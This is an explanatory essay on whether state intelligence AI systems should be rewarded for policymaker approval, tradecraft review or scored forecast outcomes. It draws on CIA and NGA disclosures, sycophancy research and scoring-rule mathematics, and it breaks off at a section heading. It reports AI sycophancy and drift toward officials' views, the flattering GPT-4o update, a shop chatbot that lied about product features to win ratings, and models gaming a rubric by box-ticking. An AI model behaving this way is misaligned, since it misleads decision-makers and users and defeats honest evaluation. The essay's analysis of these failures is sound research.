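# Rewarding state analytic AI for verified outcomes or for policymaker approval

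## What are state analytic systems, and which signals can train or grade them?

A state analytic system is an AI system that a government uses to assess events and estimate what will happen, for policymakers. The clearest public case is at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the main US foreign intelligence service. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed in a speech on 9 April 2026 that it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that no human took part in writing it. Ellis expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

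These assistants will flag trends, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards (its rules for sourcing and argument) and help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment). Ellis added that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That seems somewhat at odds with the list, because drafting key judgments involves a good part of the thinking. Ellis forecast that CIA officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

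The CIA's "first" needs some qualification. In June 2025, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, was already circulating products that no human hand had touched, as its director, Frank Whitworth, explained in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. Each carries a label showing readers, up to the president, which steps a machine performed. But these products report what an image shows, which is much easier to check than an estimate of what a foreign government will do next. The press accounts of Ellis's speech don't specify which kind of report the CIA's system wrote.

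Less is public about other governments. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI by 2024, according to Semafor. In November 2026, the London campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation which found that intelligence agencies do this work almost entirely in secret. Its companion report on the United Kingdom lists summarizing, translating and picking out key information as likely uses of AI.

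At the end of June 2026, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, promised that the agency would experiment with AI and "course-correct as we go" (Insurance Journal, 2026). That requires a way to measure whether a system is off course. For an analytic system, the measure could be how satisfied its readers are, how well its work follows the rules of analytic tradecraft, or how often its forecasts come true. Systems built around different measures may turn out quite different.

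### Who asks, who reads and who acts

Intelligence is a kind of delegation. *AI and expertise*, an article on the CIA's website by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes decision-makers as handing over both observation and interpretation to a service that can go where they cannot. The people who delegate are policymakers, military planners and operational staff. Agencies call them "customers" or "consumers", which suggests one way to grade the product, by whether the customer approves of it.

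Suppose that two neighboring states stop fighting on 1 March, and an official in a third country, who helped negotiate the ceasefire, asks whether it will hold for six months. An AI system at the official's intelligence service drafts a two-page answer. The draft gives a 70% probability that the ceasefire will hold, on the grounds that both armies are exhausted and one of the two presidents wants relief from sanctions. The official, a minister, some military planners and perhaps a few legislators read it. The minister uses it to decide whether to send monitors.

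The person who requests an analysis, the people who read it and the person who acts on it may all be different, so a grade "from the reader" depends on which reader gives it. In the United States, the best-known products are the President's Daily Brief and the assessments of the National Intelligence Council, which consolidate the views of 18 agencies. Congress also receives intelligence reports. Analytic and policymaking roles can also overlap. In October 2026, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also took charge of the White House's AI policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

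The old worry about this arrangement is politicization, the bending of analysis toward conclusions that serve a policy or its makers. This can happen without an order. The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’*, a Reuters report, cites two former officials and a current one who said that some analysts in US agencies now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The officials were anonymous and did not name the topics that analysts avoid, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. Other governments have shown a similar pattern. In WSOC-TV's *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter*, Ratcliffe described an August 2026 visit to Moscow and spoke of trying to rid President Putin of rosy assessments of the war that subordinates may have been giving him.

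Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, and it can appear in a single exchange. Drift is a gradual shift in a system's conclusions toward those that officials prefer, without new evidence for them. A system can drift even if no user states a preference to it, as long as the preference affects its grades.

### How a grade becomes behavior

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word), given the question and the text so far, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A hundred requests for a report on the ceasefire would therefore produce a hundred somewhat different drafts, some more hopeful than others. In reinforcement learning, a human or automatic grader gives each draft a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal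 parameters to make drafts with above-average rewards slightly more probable and the others slightly less, and the cycle repeats over many thousands of drafts. The grader never has to state a rule, and the algorithm uses only the number, so a high reward has the same effect whether the grader gave it for clear prose or for welcome news.

A hypothetical example shows how much a small preference among readers can matter. Suppose that before training, a model concludes that a ceasefire "will hold" in half of its drafts and "will collapse" in the other half, and that readers rate the hopeful drafts 4.2 out of 5 on average and the gloomy ones 3.8. Training that maximized only these ratings would end with only hopeful drafts. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for straying from the original model. The usual penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure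 of the distance between the old and new probabilities. With this penalty, optimal training multiplies the original odds of a hopeful draft by e^(0.4/β), where 0.4 is the gap between the two average ratings. The share of hopeful drafts rises from 50% to about 60% when β is 1, and to about 98% when β is 0.1, even though the model has received no new information about the ceasefire.

The same arithmetic would hold if the 0.4 came from accuracy. Reinforcement learning amplifies whatever gets a higher grade, so the choice of grade matters a lot.

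A grade can also be used as an evaluation signal, which helps people decide which system to choose, buy or retire, whereas a training signal changes the model's parameters. The distinction matters to intelligence agencies because an agency that buys a commercial model may have little say in how the vendor trained it. Ellis said in April that the CIA was looking to spread its AI work across several vendors, according to Defense One, and a buyer with several vendors needs a way to compare them. If it tries five models and keeps the one readers like best, it has selected for reader approval in a single step, and the losing vendors now know to train for that approval.

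Evaluation is coarser than training because it can only select among existing systems, but it can use results that take longer to arrive. For example, the outcome of a six-month forecast comes too late for this month's training run but can still inform an annual contract review.

Some proposals would blur the distinction. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, outlines a scheme in which people and AI collect, analyze and disseminate intelligence concurrently, with each activity adapting as it goes. If such a system also updated itself on its readers' reactions, feedback meant for one report would become training for the next.

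### Three grades for one report

An approval signal is a grade based on how much the reader liked or valued the analysis. In the ceasefire example, the official might give the report four stars out of five on the afternoon the draft arrives. Approval can also be less direct, as when the report gets into the minister's briefing book or the official comes back with another question. The signal is quick and easy to collect, and it is informative because readers know better than anyone whether a report answered their question in time and in words they could follow. But in March they do not know whether the ceasefire will hold, and this official also has a stake in the answer because they negotiated it.

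In tradecraft review, a reviewer grades the method behind a draft, asking where the claim about exhausted armies comes from, whether the 70% fits the cited evidence, and whether the draft considers how the ceasefire might fail. This takes hours or days, and the grade does not depend on later events. However, the reviewer mostly sees the finished page. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that the alternative hypotheses an analyst entertained and the source biases an analyst weighed "do not travel with the document", and proposes that AI tools record each step in a log that others can audit. That would help, although a model's written account of its steps may not match the computation that produced its answer. The CIA's planned assistants will compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and an automatic checker like that would only need to produce a number to serve as a reward.

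An outcome signal comes from comparing the forecast with what happened. The service must first define "hold", for instance as no clash killing more than 25 people in a day before 1 September, and choose which source it will use to judge the result. The ruling under those criteria is called the resolution. A scoring formula then turns the forecast and the resolution into a grade. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so the 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the ceasefire holds and 0.49 if it fails, and lower is better. The official's hopes do not affect the grade. But the grade arrives half a year after the forecast, and a single grade means little, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 70% forecasts fail three times in ten. Outcome signals become informative over dozens or hundreds of questions.

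The grades can easily differ. If fighting resumes in June after a border incident that no source could have foreseen, the report keeps its four stars and its good marks for method but scores poorly for accuracy. Had the peace lasted, a sloppy draft that put the chance of that at 95% would have scored very well for accuracy.

### Which claims can be scored

Outcomes can be used to score only some of the claims in an intelligence report. "The ceasefire has a 70% chance of holding until 1 September" is a forecast that can be scored once that date arrives. The claim that a president wants relief from sanctions is a judgment of motive, which may be impossible to verify until an archive opens, if ever. The claim that the ceasefire will hold because both armies are exhausted is an explanation, which could be wrong even if the ceasefire holds.

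Public statements by intelligence chiefs mix these kinds. In the interview that WSOC-TV carried in December 2026, Ratcliffe judged that Russia was unlikely to end its war in Ukraine that winter. This forecast could be scored if it replaced "unlikely" with a number and defined "end". Ratcliffe also said Putin was waiting to see whether the Ukrainians could get through another winter, but what happens by spring will not show whether that was Putin's reason.

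Some judgments are harder to grade, as a British example shows. The chief of defence intelligence, Matthew Jones, said "with some confidence" in November 2026 that Russia does not actively seek war with NATO, and named a serious miscalculation as the greatest fear, as quoted in The National's *UK spy chief sees European miscalculation as likeliest cause of conflict* (2026). Continued peace would not prove the judgment right, since Russia might want a war but be deterred from starting one, and a war would not prove it wrong, since it might begin by miscalculation. The judgment has no date attached, and hardly any event would count decisively against it. It is still useful, because a minister deciding between deterrence and reassurance needs to know Russia's intentions.

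Analysts can partly test a judgment of motive by deriving dated forecasts from it. If the president in the ceasefire example wants sanctions lifted, inspectors should probably get access by June, and that forecast can be scored. A miss would be only weak evidence against the motive, however, because the president might want relief but not enough to accept inspectors.

Outcomes can grade an estimate given as a probability, because a probability states how much uncertainty remains. Intelligence services may still object that prediction was never their job. "We cannot predict the future, but we can provide foresight to reduce uncertainty", Jones said in the same speech, which the government published as UK Ministry of Defence's *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar* (2026). The objection has force for the explanatory pages of a report, which outcomes don't grade.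 A system could learn to report honest probabilities in its forecasts while slanting the explanations around them toward whatever its readers liked.

### What is public about the signals in use

The CIA has not made public which signal, if any, it uses to train or grade its report-writing system. The accounts of Ellis's speech list tasks but give no measure of success. Standards also seem unsettled within the profession. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* lists among the open questions what confidence level should accompany machine-generated insights and what rules should govern AI-generated content in finished intelligence.

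More is known about the NGA, whose systems do a narrower job. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes improving the accuracy of its Maven image-analysis models until they meet or exceed human performance at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. This resembles an outcome signal, except that the models are checked against what is in the image now rather than what happens later. In September 2024 the agency also announced a pilot program to accredit imagery models. According to NGA (2024), the accreditation examines how soundly a program develops and tests its model, so it is an evaluation signal, rather like a tradecraft review of the model's builders.

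Public material also mentions approval, but as a measure of the agency and not, as far as outsiders can tell, of its software. In NGA's *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), Whitworth listed among the year's accomplishments the continued rise in the timeliness and relevance of NGA products with Cabinet-level readers, and cited a nearly eightfold increase in key publication rates over three years. No evidence shows that such figures are used to train any model. But an agency head reports them with pride, so a manager who has to justify an AI system to that head will probably cite similar numbers. Because the signals used to train or grade state systems aren't public, evidence about their effects has to come from human analysts and from language models outside government.

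## What does a reward for policymaker approval teach an analyst or a model?

Human analysts have worked with approval signals for decades. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) attaches a voluntary questionnaire to its finished intelligence products, and readers rate usefulness, timeliness and other qualities on five-point scales, according to *DHS Office of Intelligence and Analysis*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Readers can also report on that office's *Customer Feedback Form* how satisfied they are with a product's relevance to their mission. Agencies track readership too. In a 2009 notice about a pilot survey, DHS said managers would use the results to learn which state and local officials were looking at its products, and to make changes that raised customer satisfaction. The most senior readers react in person to a briefer, who can take their questions and complaints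 back to the analysts.

The resulting records can be sparse. In June 2003, only 5 percent of the product of the National Security Agency (NSA)'s signals intelligence branch had documented feedback, according to *Customer Feedback Made Easier* (2003), an item in the internal newsletter SIDtoday, which Edward Snowden later leaked. A model trained on records like these would learn from the few readers who replied.

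### What readers are good at judging

Policymakers' ratings are most informative about timeliness, relevance and clarity, and agencies have learned from them. *Surveying Intelligence Consumers* (1989), an article in the CIA's journal, compares a survey of 234 senior officials of the Reagan administration with an earlier one of 133 former Carter officials. About 74% of the Reagan officials found in-depth intelligence studies useful, and 73% said the same of newspapers and other non-intelligence sources. No accuracy score would have revealed that the CIA's analytic branches were putting over 60% of their production effort into daily publications, periodicals and hardcover studies, the products that officials requested least. Oral briefings, mostly done at an official's request, took 10%.

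There is a good case for rewarding approval. A forecast that arrives after the minister has decided about the ceasefire monitors is of little use, however accurate. A system graded only on outcomes could also score very well with precise forecasts about things nobody has to decide. Readers also have knowledge of their own. The official who negotiated the ceasefire has met both presidents, so a low rating from that official may point to a mistake.

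The profession's rules give some weight to readers' needs. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US agencies, requires analysis to be timely and relevant to customers. The Strategy Bridge's *Feedback Driven Decisions and the Evolution of Intelligence Analysis* argues that analysts will struggle to improve without more consistent and substantive feedback from readers. Even the WMD Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, wanted more pressure from policymakers. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) urged them to question analysts sharply about what the analysts didn't know, and denied that this amounts to politicization.

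But a high rating can be hard to interpret. In fiscal year 2022, 89 percent of those who returned the DHS questionnaire were very or somewhat satisfied with the product's usefulness, yet GAO heard concerns in customer interviews that didn't fit such a high figure. People who answer a voluntary questionnaire may differ from those who don't. The answer choices also matter. The Carter-era survey offered more negative options than the Reagan-era one, which skewed the results of both. Better survey design can fix problems like these, but readers would still have only their own opinion to compare a forecast with.

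### Prendergast's yes men

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, the economist Canice Prendergast (1993) analyzed what happens when a firm judges workers by a supervisor's opinion. The firm needs a worker to put effort into finding something out but has no objective measure of the result, so it relies on subjective evaluation, in which the supervisor compares the worker's findings with what the supervisor already believes. This motivates effort because, if both are trying to estimate the same fact, a worker who investigates carefully will tend to land closer to the supervisor's estimate. But the worker can also get closer by guessing what the supervisor thinks. Prendergast showed that the incentive to conform results from the firm's need to induce effort, so it appears even though nobody at the firm wants flattery.

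A simplified numerical case shows the size of the effect. Suppose an analyst's evidence suggests that a ceasefire will last four months, and the analyst has heard secondhand that the official expects ten. Let the analyst's evidence and the official's opinion be equally reliable, each with an error variance of 1, and let the rumor about the official's opinion add a further error variance of 1. (All the errors are independent, and nobody has other information about how long the ceasefire will last.)

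An honest analyst should give the rumor some weight, because the official also has relevant knowledge. The analyst's own evidence suggests the ceasefire will last four months, with a variance of 1, and the rumor suggests ten months, with a variance of 2. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives two-thirds of four plus one-third of ten, or six months.

If the analyst's grade instead falls with the squared distance between the report and the official's opinion, the report with the best expected grade is the analyst's best estimate of that opinion. The rumor is now the better guide, with variance 1. The analyst's own evidence has variance 2 because it differs from the official's opinion by two independent errors. The weights therefore swap, and the best report becomes one-third of 4 plus two-thirds of 10, or eight months. Moving from four months to six is sensible updating,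 but the further move to eight is conformity. Without the rumor, the grade would have done no harm, because the analyst's best guess of the official's opinion would have been four months, the same as the honest estimate.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Conformity is also likely to centralize decisions, presumably because a boss learns little from subordinates who repeat the boss's views. Prendergast (1999) later explained that firms still use subjective evaluation because a contract can't specify everything that matters in a complex job, and paying for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. Intelligence analysis looks like a job with these problems.

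The conformity argument also applies fairly well to AI systems. To conform, a language model needs some clue to the reader's opinion, and it will usually have one. The official may hint at the hoped-for answer when asking the question, earlier requests may be in the system's memory, and the public text used for training includes senior policymakers' speeches. Training favors whichever drafts get better ratings, so a model can learn to conform without trying to please anyone.

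The argument about effort applies less well to a language model. Prendergast's firm tolerates some conformity because a worker with no incentive would slack off, but a model doesn't dislike work. It does need training to acquire skill, but the rewards used in that training needn't come from the people who read its reports. An agency therefore loses less by removing reader approval from training than a firm does by giving up performance pay.

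The AI case is worse in some ways. The official in the example had an unbiased estimate, whereas a real policymaker may be expressing a hope. If the official's figure of ten months contained no information, the honest answer would stay at four, but the grade would still pull the report toward ten. Human analysts may also accept a bad rating to protect their professional reputation, but a model will do so only if some other part of its training teaches it to. Analysts in a large agency also guess differently about what their readers want, while a slant learned by one widely used model could show up in all of its reports at once.

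### Briefs that seemed to sell

The clearest official account of intelligence written to win over its readers is the WMD Commission's review of the daily briefs before the Iraq war. The commission found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and that the President's Daily Brief and its more widely distributed companion were even more misleading than the agencies' formal estimate of October 2002. The briefs used attention-grabbing headlines and repeated reports so often that a handful of sources looked like many. In some cases, senior policymakers received reports suggesting that Iraq had weapons programs but not the later information that cast doubt on them. The commission wrote that the briefs seemed to be "selling" intelligence to keep customers interested, above all the president.

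Readers' questions could add to the effect. An official who asked about a briefing item would typically get the answer as another item in the same format, which other officials then read, so one official's curiosity could make a topic look important to all of them.

The commission's finding is about holding readers' attention, which is different from telling them what they want to hear. An approval signal based on readership would probably reward alarm, since alarming reports get read, whereas one based on satisfaction might reward reassurance. A system trained on both could produce alarming reports about threats the official already worries about and reassuring ones about the rest.

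This is only moderate evidence that approval corrupts analysis. The commission inferred the motive from the style of the briefs, and it blamed the failure mainly on poor collection, errors of analysis and a failure to say how much rested on assumption. The analysts who worked on Iraqi weapons all denied that political pressure had changed their judgments, although the commission thought their environment discouraged skepticism about the conventional wisdom. Their denials don't rule out Prendergast's mechanism, because it requires no pressure and an analyst may gradually learn what policymakers like without noticing.

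### How preference data rewards agreement

Chatbots provide more direct evidence, because their developers train them on approval. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters pick which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

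The Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for the reward model, sets the gap between two responses' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If two responses are otherwise equally good and raters pick the one that agrees with them 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 and the gap is about 0.4. The hopeful and gloomy ceasefire drafts in the earlier example had the same gap, and the model wrote almost only hopeful ones when the penalty was weak, so agreement can dominate what the model writes even if it sways few raters.

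Raters also reward correct answers when they can recognize them, which discourages a model from agreeing with a user's mistakes. This effect is weakest for forecasts, because a rater can look up whether Canberra is in New Zealand but not whether a ceasefire will hold.

Researchers have been describing the result, sycophancy, for several years. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues distinguished between changing answers to fit a user's beliefs, adjusting feedback to a user's preferences and repeating a user's mistakes. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history in a review of 70 papers. It also reports a survey of 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems.

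The experts agreed much less about which behaviors count as sycophancy. OpenAI reported that it had made changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, but ELEPHANT, a benchmark built on open-ended requests for advice, still found the model substantially sycophantic. SycEval, which tests whether models give in when a user disputes a factual answer, ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic of the models it covered, while ELEPHANT ranked it the least sycophantic of its own set. Newer models have since replaced these, but an agency could still pass its AI system on one test and miss a failure that another would catch.

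An intelligence assessment is more likely to mislead a minister through selective evidence, convenient hedging or a missing alternative than through open flattery. These subtler problems have been studied less. Ye and colleagues counted 44 papers about models that openly abandon a correct answer in favor of a user's error, and 16 about models that favor a user's opinion through framing or omission. Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how models under sustained pressure soften a correct assessment over several turns, with no single reply amounting to a reversal. Their work is relevant when an official keeps arguing with the system.

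Work by Rathje and colleagues (2025), also covered in the review, suggests that readers' ratings would be poor at detecting this. They separated two components of sycophantic replies and found that validating language mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided facts mainly made their attitudes more extreme. If officials respond in the same way, their ratings will mostly reflect the validation, and the one-sided evidence will make their views more extreme with little effect on those ratings.

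Atwell and colleagues (2025) count a model as sycophantic to the extent that it moves toward a user's stated position further than a rational reasoner would on the same evidence. In the ceasefire example, that is the difference between six months and eight. This definition suits state analytic systems particularly well because it works even when nobody knows the right answer yet. But testers have to decide what a rational reasoner would have concluded, which could be contentious for a real intelligence question.

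### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case of approval training going wrong in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considers these ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

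User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the users' reaction, and later said this was the wrong decision. Because user ratings had helped shape the model, testing whether users liked it was unlikely to reveal that it had become too agreeable. An agency that trains an analytic system on its readers' ratings and then evaluates it by reader satisfaction would probably miss the same problem.

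The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Still, in what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said user feedback had likely amplified the problem.

OpenAI caught the problem quickly. It monitored early use over the weekend and started a full rollback on Monday 28 April. A classified system, by contrast, might have a few dozen senior readers, who might also be the least likely to complain, and a slanted estimate is harder to spot than gushing praise.

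### Ratings given after the consequences

OpenAI concluded in its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had already tested a version of this idea in *RLHS*, in which raters judge advice only after seeing its outcome.

The researchers' main test was a simulated shop. A chatbot could see a table of three products' features, and a customer who couldn't see the table had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, chose whether to buy and then compared two chatbots' service. It made this comparison straight after the conversation in one condition, and after learning how the purchase had turned out in the other. The researchers also computed the customer's true utility: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product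 that failed the customer's requirement, and otherwise the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. For example, the chatbot would claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together. The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained on each type of rating.

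| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome. Their initial satisfaction correlated significantly with how well they had done when they used the honest chatbot, but not when they used the one trained on immediate ratings. Training on the immediate rating seems to have ruined it as a measure of how well shoppers did, so managers who relied on it would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

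Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the rater has to predict. Someone who rates advice immediately is rating the result they expect, and the advice shapes that expectation, so a chatbot can raise its score by making the customer too optimistic. Having the customer rate the advice after seeing the outcome removes that opportunity. The outcome can even be simulated, provided the advice being rated doesn't influence the simulation.

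It is unclear how far this would help an intelligence service. The training used simulated customers and small models, and the shop had a table that settled whether a television met the requirement, but no such table exists for a ceasefire. A simulated future would be generated from a model's existing assumptions about the region, so training on it might teach a system to present those assumptions without overstating them, but not whether they are right.

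An official who rates the March report in September will know whether the ceasefire held, but may blame a sound 70% forecast for a single miss. Delayed approval is less open to flattery than immediate approval, but it is still an opinion, and scoring the miss with a formula would be fairer.

### Grading the method instead

Tradecraft review takes the grade away from the reader altogether. The US rules are in Directive 203, which requires every agency to run a regular program that evaluates its analysis against common standards. Analysis must be objective, timely, based on all available sources and independent of political considerations, so an analyst may not shape it to advocate for a particular audience or policy. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards. Analysts should:

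- describe the quality and credibility of their sources
- express and explain uncertainty
- separate information from assumptions and judgments
- analyze alternatives
- show relevance to the customer
- argue clearly and logically
- explain how judgments have changed or stayed consistent
- make accurate judgments
- use effective visual information where appropriate

Some of these criteria would work directly against a slant. A draft that leaves out the case for the ceasefire collapsing should lose marks on alternatives. Others are less strict than they look. ODNI ties words of probability to numerical ranges, and "likely" covers 55% to 80%, so a system's estimate could drift from 56% to 79% while its wording stayed the same.

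Evaluators use a 26-page rating scale that ODNI has not published. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes it as grading most of the tradecraft standards from "poor" to "excellent". For accuracy, though, the grades are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how an analyst states a judgment rather than whether it came true. Reviewers probably can't avoid this when they grade a judgment before the event. The scale covers the nine tradecraft standards, but independence from politics is a separate standard in the directive, so it doesn't get its own score.

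Reviewers also disagree a lot. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, trained 15 people to use a lightly adapted version of the scale and had each of them grade the same 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts as poor below 0.40. A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.366. Averaging three raters raised it to 0.608, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.897. Dropping the standard on visual information raised a three-person panel's reliability to 0.759, nearly as much as doubling the panel would. The raters were graduates and doctoral students in the humanities who were new to the scale, so experienced reviewers might agree more. But real reports are harder to grade than self-contained exercises.

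For training an AI system, a shared habit of rewarding the wrong thing is a bigger worry than random disagreement between raters, because averaging removes much of the disagreement but not the shared habit. The raters complained of "box-ticking", meaning that the scale gave marks for the presence of a feature, such as headings that separate evidence from judgment, even when the content was weak. One noted that a probability with no explanation could score better than one with a mistaken explanation. Language models are very good at producing the expected form, so a model rewarded on this scale could easily learn to include an alternatives section in every report, with alternatives chosen because they are easy to dismiss.

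The scale does seem to measure something about reasoning. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) compared novices' grades with the judgments of experts who had helped to develop the test problems, and found at least a moderate correlation, which improved with training. But the paper did not test the assumption that better reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. National Intelligence University (2024), a US government institution, says that using the standards is necessary but not sufficient for quality.

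The October 2002 estimate on Iraq shows why a well-argued estimate can still be inaccurate. Long after its findings had begun to collapse, one of its main drafters told the WMD Commission that it still deserved an "A". The commission took this to mean that the estimate had met the agencies' own standards, which it thought were too low. Directive 203, issued later, sets higher standards. But the commission also considered how the agencies could have argued the estimate better, by setting aside their nearly worthless secret reports and openly inferring from Saddam Hussein's past conduct that Iraq still had weapons programs. The commission thought such an estimate would have been far more defensible but still wrong.

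## How does scoring forecasts reward honest probabilities, and what if approval is mixed in?

The scoring formula determines which stated probability earns a system the best expected score, and some sensible-looking formulas reward exaggeration. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Only a strictly proper rule gives a system a reason to state 30% rather than 25% or 35% when the evidence supports 30%.

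The Brier score is strictly proper. Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), after weather forecasters had argued for more than half a century about how to grade their work. The score is the squared difference from the earlier ceasefire example, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

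Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so scores on a yes-or-no question range from 0 to 2. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, used that version in its ACE forecasting tournament, which Merkle and Hartman (2018) analyze in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. The tournament's scores on yes-or-no questions need halving to be comparable with the ones here.

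The logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. A 70% forecast receives a penalty of 0.36 if it comes true and 1.20 if it fails. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats near-certain forecasts. If one system gives a war a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the war breaks out, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

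### Why the honest report scores best

Let q be the probability that the evidence supports and p the probability that the system reports. With probability q the event happens and the Brier loss is (1 − p)². Otherwise the loss is p². The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The reported probability p does not affect q(1 − q), which is the uncertainty left in the question. The other term is zero when p equals q and positive everywhere else, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss. The logarithmic score has the same property. Its expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting the slope with respect to p to zero again gives p = q.

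Suppose the news about the ceasefire has worsened and the evidence now supports only a 30% chance that it holds. The official who negotiated it would like to hear 80%. An honest report has an expected Brier loss of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Reporting 80% adds 0.5², for a total of 0.46, more than double the honest loss. But because the added loss is the square of the distortion, small distortions are barely penalized. Reporting 40% adds only 0.1², for a total of 0.22.

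These are averages, and a single outcome can reward the wrong report. If the ceasefire holds, as it will three times in ten, the 80% forecast scores 0.04, better than the honest forecast's 0.49. Levy (2025) illustrates this with a die in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. The right probability for a six is one in six, but when a six comes up, training on that roll rewards an answer of 100% the most. Detecting a forecast shaded by ten points therefore takes many resolved questions.

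### Difficulty, discrimination and calibration

Over a set of questions, evaluators can split the average Brier score into three parts by grouping forecasts that state the same probability:

average Brier score = difficulty − discrimination + calibration error.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and half the events happen. Always answering 50%, the base rate, would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is the difficulty of the set. The system says 80% on 50 questions, and 35 of those events (70%) happen. It says 20% on the other 50, and 15 of those events (30%) happen. Each group's frequency is 0.2 from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.2² = 0.04. Each stated probability is 0.1 from its group's frequency, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The system's average score is 0.25 − 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.22.

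*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) applied this split to 1,514 forecasts from real intelligence reports. The average score was 0.074, which is difficulty (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016).

A system can improve its average score by answering easier questions. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same situations. A popular correction, the skill score, measures improvement over a reference forecast such as the base rate, but they note that it is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. When the skill score is based on the Brier score, the gain from reporting dishonest probabilities shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

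The split can also hide a slant. Suppose a system adds ten points to the probability of events that officials want and subtracts ten from that of events they fear. Its 40% forecasts then include welcome events that happen 30% of the time and unwelcome ones that happen 50% of the time. If there are equal numbers of each, 40% of them happen overall, so the calibration error is zero. The slant still worsens the total score, but it appears as poorer discrimination, which an evaluator could easily attribute to hard questions. Computing calibration separately for welcome and unwelcome events would expose the slant, but only if someone had recorded in advance which were which.

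### Grading only right or wrong

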